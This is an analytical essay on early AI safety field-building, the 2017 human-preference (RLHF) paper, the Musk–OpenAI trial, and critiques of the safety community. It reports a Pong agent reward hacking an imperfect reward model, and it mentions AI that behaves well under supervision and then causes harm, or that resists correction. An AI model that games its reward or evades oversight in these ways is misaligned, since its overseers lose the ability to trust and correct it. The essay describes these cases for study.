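Comparing countries could help to separate these causes, because researchers everywhere could see AI improving, while the early funders gave most of their money to groups in North America and Britain. ETO found that Chinese organisations were less prominent in AI safety than in other AI research, as one would expect if that money had made a difference. But according to ETO's *AI safety*, annual safety articles with Chinese authors grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, against 66 per cent for American authors, so the subject can spread quickly where those funders did little. ETO defines AI safety very broadly and counts only articles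 in English, so we can learn little from either comparison about the kind of safety research that FLI and Open Philanthropy wanted.

A better test would compare FLI's first grantees with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Papers published from 2019 onwards would be most revealing, because the grantees' money ran out in 2018, when Farquhar worried that the field would face a "funding cliff". Grantees who had merely relabelled their research had little reason to mention safety after that, while real recruits would have looked for other money to continue. If the grantees' later papers resembled those of the unsuccessful applicants, the grants had probably changed very little.

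### Comparing the efforts

The early efforts differed in what they cost and whom they reached, and some left much better evidence than others.

| Effort | Money or time | Whom it reached | Main channel | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference | Four days for about 77 people | Senior AI researchers and existing safety groups | Legitimacy | Fair: prominent sceptics signed the letter, but few reported changing their minds |
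| FLI's first grants | $6.7 million | 37 lead researchers and their groups | Legitimacy, some recruitment | Good for extra spending, weak for recruitment |
| CHAI, Mila and the first doctoral fellows | $9.2 million | Students and professors | Recruitment | Fair: some careers are traceable, but there is no comparison group |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $30 million | One company | Influence on its decisions, jobs for safety researchers | Weak: no published review |
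| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Six authors' time | Anyone who read machine-learning papers | Norms | Good for norms, weak for recruitment |
| ICML and NIPS workshops | Mostly the organisers' time | Conference participants | Legitimacy | Good, though "reliability" was an easy subject to accept |
| MIRI's 2015 summer programme | Three weeks of teaching | A small invited group | Recruitment | Good but small: MIRI gained three researchers, two of them part-time |

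The cheapest efforts have some of the best evidence of impact. One reason may be that they suited their audience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI experts in 2022. Machine-learning researchers preferred material that was more technical, less philosophical, and written for them by others in their field. The 2016 agenda fits that description almost exactly.

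An effort may have had a large effect even if the evidence for it is weak. A seat on OpenAI's board could have mattered more than everything else in the table, for better or worse, but its effect is hard to judge because it was one relationship with one company and there is nothing similar to compare it with. A workshop's effects are easier to see, even if they are smaller, because it leaves a public record of papers and organisers.

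The efforts also depended on one another, which makes it hard to divide the credit. FLI's grants, for example, supported people behind both the 2016 agenda and the first ICML workshop. Suppose a student read the agenda, met her future supervisor at a workshop and then won a fellowship, and would have given up if any of the three had been missing. Each effort made the difference between her joining the field and not, so adding up their separate effects would count one researcher three times.

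## Whether the early technical results mattered more than the field

Comparing conferences, grants and fellowships by how many people they brought in leaves out whatever the research achieved. If even one early result proved very useful, it could be wrong to say that early work mattered mainly for people, legitimacy and norms. The best candidate is a 2017 method for training machines by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, so critics also cite it as evidence that safety researchers sped up AI.

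### A backflip in under an hour

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They started from the problem of the wrong objective. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to reward it for scrambling an egg well. A person could demonstrate the task, but some robots' bodies are too unlike ours for anyone to show them how to move. A person could also score everything the robot does, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to score.

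Their solution was to train a second system, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and to let it do nearly all the scoring. Three things happen at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good or decline to compare them.
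3. Another algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) ÷ [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

The difference between two players' chess ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. If the first clip scores 3 and the second scores 1, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the person picks the first. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, so unexpected choices change the model most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 88 per cent to 84.

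"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agents did nearly as well as agents that could see the score. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a lot in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, the agents beat a standard agent that could see the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

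The method also taught behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, so the backflip doesn't show that an untrained person could have taught it. But contractors with no knowledge of the system supplied most of the comparisons for the standard tasks. At the US minimum wage, about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train an agent on a game.

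In some tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that chose whichever clip had the higher real score. When the program gave all its feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going forever. This was reward hacking: the reward model had captured only part of the real score, and the agent exploited what it missed. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent learned.

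### From Atari to ChatGPT

Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how it reached language models. Paul Christiano built a prototype with Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which completed its first project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team and helped refine the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products. Jan Leike took charge when Christiano left at the start of 2021.

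The three steps for training a chat assistant are much the same, except that people compare written answers instead of video clips. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record.

This history is evidence against the view of sceptics in 2014 that early safety research would not apply to later systems. Five years after researchers tested the method on Atari games, companies were using it as part of training a very different kind of AI. Ord had suggested that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. That estimate looks far too low for this paper, although the paper came out three years after he wrote.

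The sceptics could reply that ChatGPT is not the kind of system Bostrom worried about. Christiano himself expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems with more capable systems, because people would find it hard to judge the consequences of those systems' actions. A system might also behave well under supervision and then do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study its failures and develop better methods. RLHF has clearly made AI systems more useful and better behaved in ordinary conversation, but nobody knows how much it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

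### A direct result or a product of field-building?

The 2017 paper was a direct technical result, but field-building had helped its authors. Christiano had worked on a related idea with his grant from FLI. He and Dario Amodei had co-written the 2016 agenda. Amodei, by then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. Leike had worked at FHI, and Shane Legg, another co-author, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Christiano and his colleagues also described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell's group had developed partly with FLI's money.

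But most of these people were interested in safety before anyone funded them. Dewey told effective altruists in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was neither funding nor directly involved in the collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. He was pleased that the safety teams of two possible competitors were working together. The early conferences may have contributed more to the teams' willingness to collaborate than to the technical idea.

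Other researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers. The earlier work involved much simpler tasks. By Christiano's account, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. Safety researchers had an unusual reason to try anyway, since they expected to need human judgement for goals that nobody could write down.

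Somebody would probably have developed RLHF eventually. Christiano argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that others would develop it. If so, the early work brought the method forward by some unknown amount, perhaps a few years. The early RLHF paper supports both sides of the argument, because the safety field would have existed without it, but people in that field probably made it appear sooner.

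Even one paper may be enough for the early results to have mattered more than the field. Suppose, for illustration, that the results of 49 early papers are worth one unit each and those of a fiftieth are worth 1,000. Anyone who picks a paper at random and calls its results unimportant will be right 98 per cent of the time. Yet the results are worth 1,049 units in total, so if the papers' value in recruits and legitimacy is 500, they mattered mainly for their results. The sceptics' argument was about the typical early result, and it is easy to mistake that for an argument about the total. Karnofsky's hits-based approach to giving should have made Open Philanthropy especially alert to the difference.

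### The charge that safety researchers sped up AI

If the 2017 paper was so useful, it may also have done harm. The strongest version of the charge is that people who feared advanced AI, and who thought making it safe would take time, reduced the time available. Fear of Google led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's direction led to Anthropic. A safety technique then helped turn chatbots into a mass-market product, and the money that followed started a race. If that is right, some of the field's best recruits made the problem more urgent, even though they would count as successes if the field were judged by its number of safety researchers.

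Elon Musk made a similar claim in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow down. He is an unreliable source, because he competes with both companies through xAI and had just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI. But he was also admitting a mistake, which makes the claim less likely to be self-serving.

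Musk testified in the lawsuit that a remark by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was "the reason OpenAI exists." According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Musk told the jury in Oakland, California, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk wanted the opposite of Google, and he took that to be an open-source non-profit.

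Musk was describing a private conversation, so his testimony is weak evidence of exactly what Page said, but it is better evidence of his own motive, because he had been warning the public about AI since 2014. His lawyers also showed the jury OpenAI's 2015 founding charter. The passages quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* promise "open source technology for the public benefit" and say OpenAI is not organised for anyone's private gain. They are about openness and ownership, and neither mentions safety.

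OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury a different account of Musk. He said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not have total control (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He also said that Musk had "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough", which, if true, means that at least one founder who feared AI also wanted to build it quickly.

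The court never decided between these accounts. On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). She had also limited an expert's testimony to the jury about extinction risk, and remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same business given those risks.

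### How much of the race was their doing?

Musk's concern came more from the ideas and warnings of 2014 than from the later grants and workshops. He and Ilya Sutskever, whom he later recruited from Google, both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, the year they helped found OpenAI. That could be a coincidence, since Musk already knew many people in AI. The field-builders' clearest contributions came after OpenAI opened, when several safety researchers joined it and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million.

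Musk gave OpenAI $38 million. A Microsoft executive testified that his company had spent more than $100 billion on its partnership with OpenAI, according to iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Musk's and Open Philanthropy's money together come to less than 0.1 per cent of that. But the comparison understates the importance of the early money, because Microsoft could invest in OpenAI only after it had been founded.

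Perhaps another laboratory would have done the same things a little later. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, needed so little computing power that a university could have built it. But no university did, and Google at first chose not to enlarge its language models aggressively. OpenAI therefore very likely made some difference to the timing.

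Anthropic's case is similar. Scene Wiki's *Anthropic*, an index of Scott Alexander's later blog, quotes him as writing that "some OpenAI safety researchers struck out on their own" to start it. People usually defend such a company by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful people among its leading developers. Musk wanted an alternative to Google for much the same reason. Anyone who distrusts the existing companies can use this argument to justify starting another, and each new company adds to the competition. The argument may still be right in a particular case, but only if the new company is careful enough to make up for the extra pressure it puts on the others.

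### A few weeks or a few months

The dispute over RLHF is narrower, and people have at least tried to quantify it. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because he thought it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3, which had attracted far less public attention.

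Christiano thought other differences mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it very easy to try. He also thought most people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out soon anyway. As a rough comparison, he cited text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on examples of good answers, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with a reward model. In comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter warned that OpenAI might also have changed the data or other methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

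The first commenter later found evidence he considered better. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was sometimes aggressive towards users. It had apparently not been trained with RLHF, and the commenter called it economically unviable. This suggests that RLHF may matter more for preventing terrible answers that embarrass a company than for improving the average one. But the commenter was an outsider guessing at how Sydney was trained, and others replied that Microsoft might simply have used poor examples.

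Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. They agreed that total investment in AI was about $200–500 billion a year, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

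Christiano had an obvious interest in a low figure, and neither man had a model that others could check. Even sixteen weeks is short compared with the time most forecasters expected to have. But both estimates concern one product and leave out the larger question of what effect OpenAI's existence had. Christiano conceded that the stronger case against people like him was that they had helped train large language models at all.

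Another commenter put the charge as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it. If they wouldn't have, the researchers are responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. A simple formula makes his point. Let *t* be how much sooner RLHF arrived because of safety researchers, *b* the yearly benefit to safety of having it, and *h* the yearly harm from faster progress in AI. The net effect is roughly

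*t* × (*b* − *h*)

A smaller *t* reduces both the credit and the blame. Someone who calls RLHF the great technical success of early safety research cannot also say it had no effect on the speed of AI progress because others would have done it. Whether the work was good on balance depends on *b* and *h*, and nobody has measured either.

Christiano thought *b* was larger. He argued that most effective safety research would happen when people had more capable systems to study, and that holding back a useful method would lead to more sudden progress later. A commenter asked why it would not be better to have the capable systems and then agree not to rush. That would be better, but few people in 2017 had any idea how to reach such an agreement.

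### Critics of the field's culture

Some scholars have a different complaint, that the field-builders recruited people successfully but created a community too inclined to confirm its own beliefs. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. It concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

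Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university group, joins web forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Each step exposes the student to more of the same ideas. They also stress the role of money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for research, media and organisations that spread these ideas, then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. The community kept its influence because its members by then worked throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

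The description of the imaginary student fits several real careers, including Marius Hobbhahn's. But most successful fields train newcomers in shared beliefs, pay them and give them prizes, so it is hard to tell how unusual AI safety is without comparing it with another young field. Explaining how people came to hold a belief also doesn't refute it. The stronger criticism is that if forecasters, funders and researchers read the same forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Karnofsky had worried about this in 2016.

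The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quoted its editors' argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. According to the notes to a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues more bluntly that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" keeps the community going, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. That may apply to recent arguments about racing China, but it is a poor explanation of a field that began with worries about scenarios like the paperclip maximizer and, in Musk's case, about Google.

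The community has said little in reply. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, one reader complained that the introduction was hard to read and that he could not find its main point. Transformer made a related criticism in an article on insularity, arguing that by building their own institutions, safety researchers had escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader gave that article a more substantial answer, replying that most researchers on the MATS training programme publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. The conference counts support this reply, at least for technical work, since by 2026 most safety papers had no verified link to the organisations and funders of the early community. There is no such record of outside participation in strategy and forecasting.

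### Safety research that was already there

A second critique concerns what the early field-builders' idea of AI safety left out. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from eleven influential ones. They kept 383 after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts.

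Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk they addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code. MIRI's favourite problems were therefore the rarest in the sample. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on aircraft, medicines and computer security. They warned that presenting AI safety as mainly about extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and turn people who reject the extinction argument against safety measures generally.

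Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method made some of this result likely. "Robust" is a standard word in papers about noisy data, so their search was bound to find many such papers, although they dropped those that gave no clear safety motive. They also left out web forums and most preprints, where people worried about existential risk publish much of their work, a limitation they acknowledged. Their review shows that a large body of safety research existed outside the community Ahmed described, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not test whether talk of extinction had driven anyone away.

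The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They found that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The early field-builders get less credit under a broad definition, because much of the work it includes existed without them. A narrow definition gives them more credit but makes the 2017 paper look less typical of the field, since many of the earlier researchers it built on had no special interest in advanced AI.

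Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's advice is close to what FLI had already tried in its open letter and what Amodei and his co-authors had tried in their 2016 agenda. If people later came to see AI safety as only about extinction, they did so despite how its most successful early documents introduced it.
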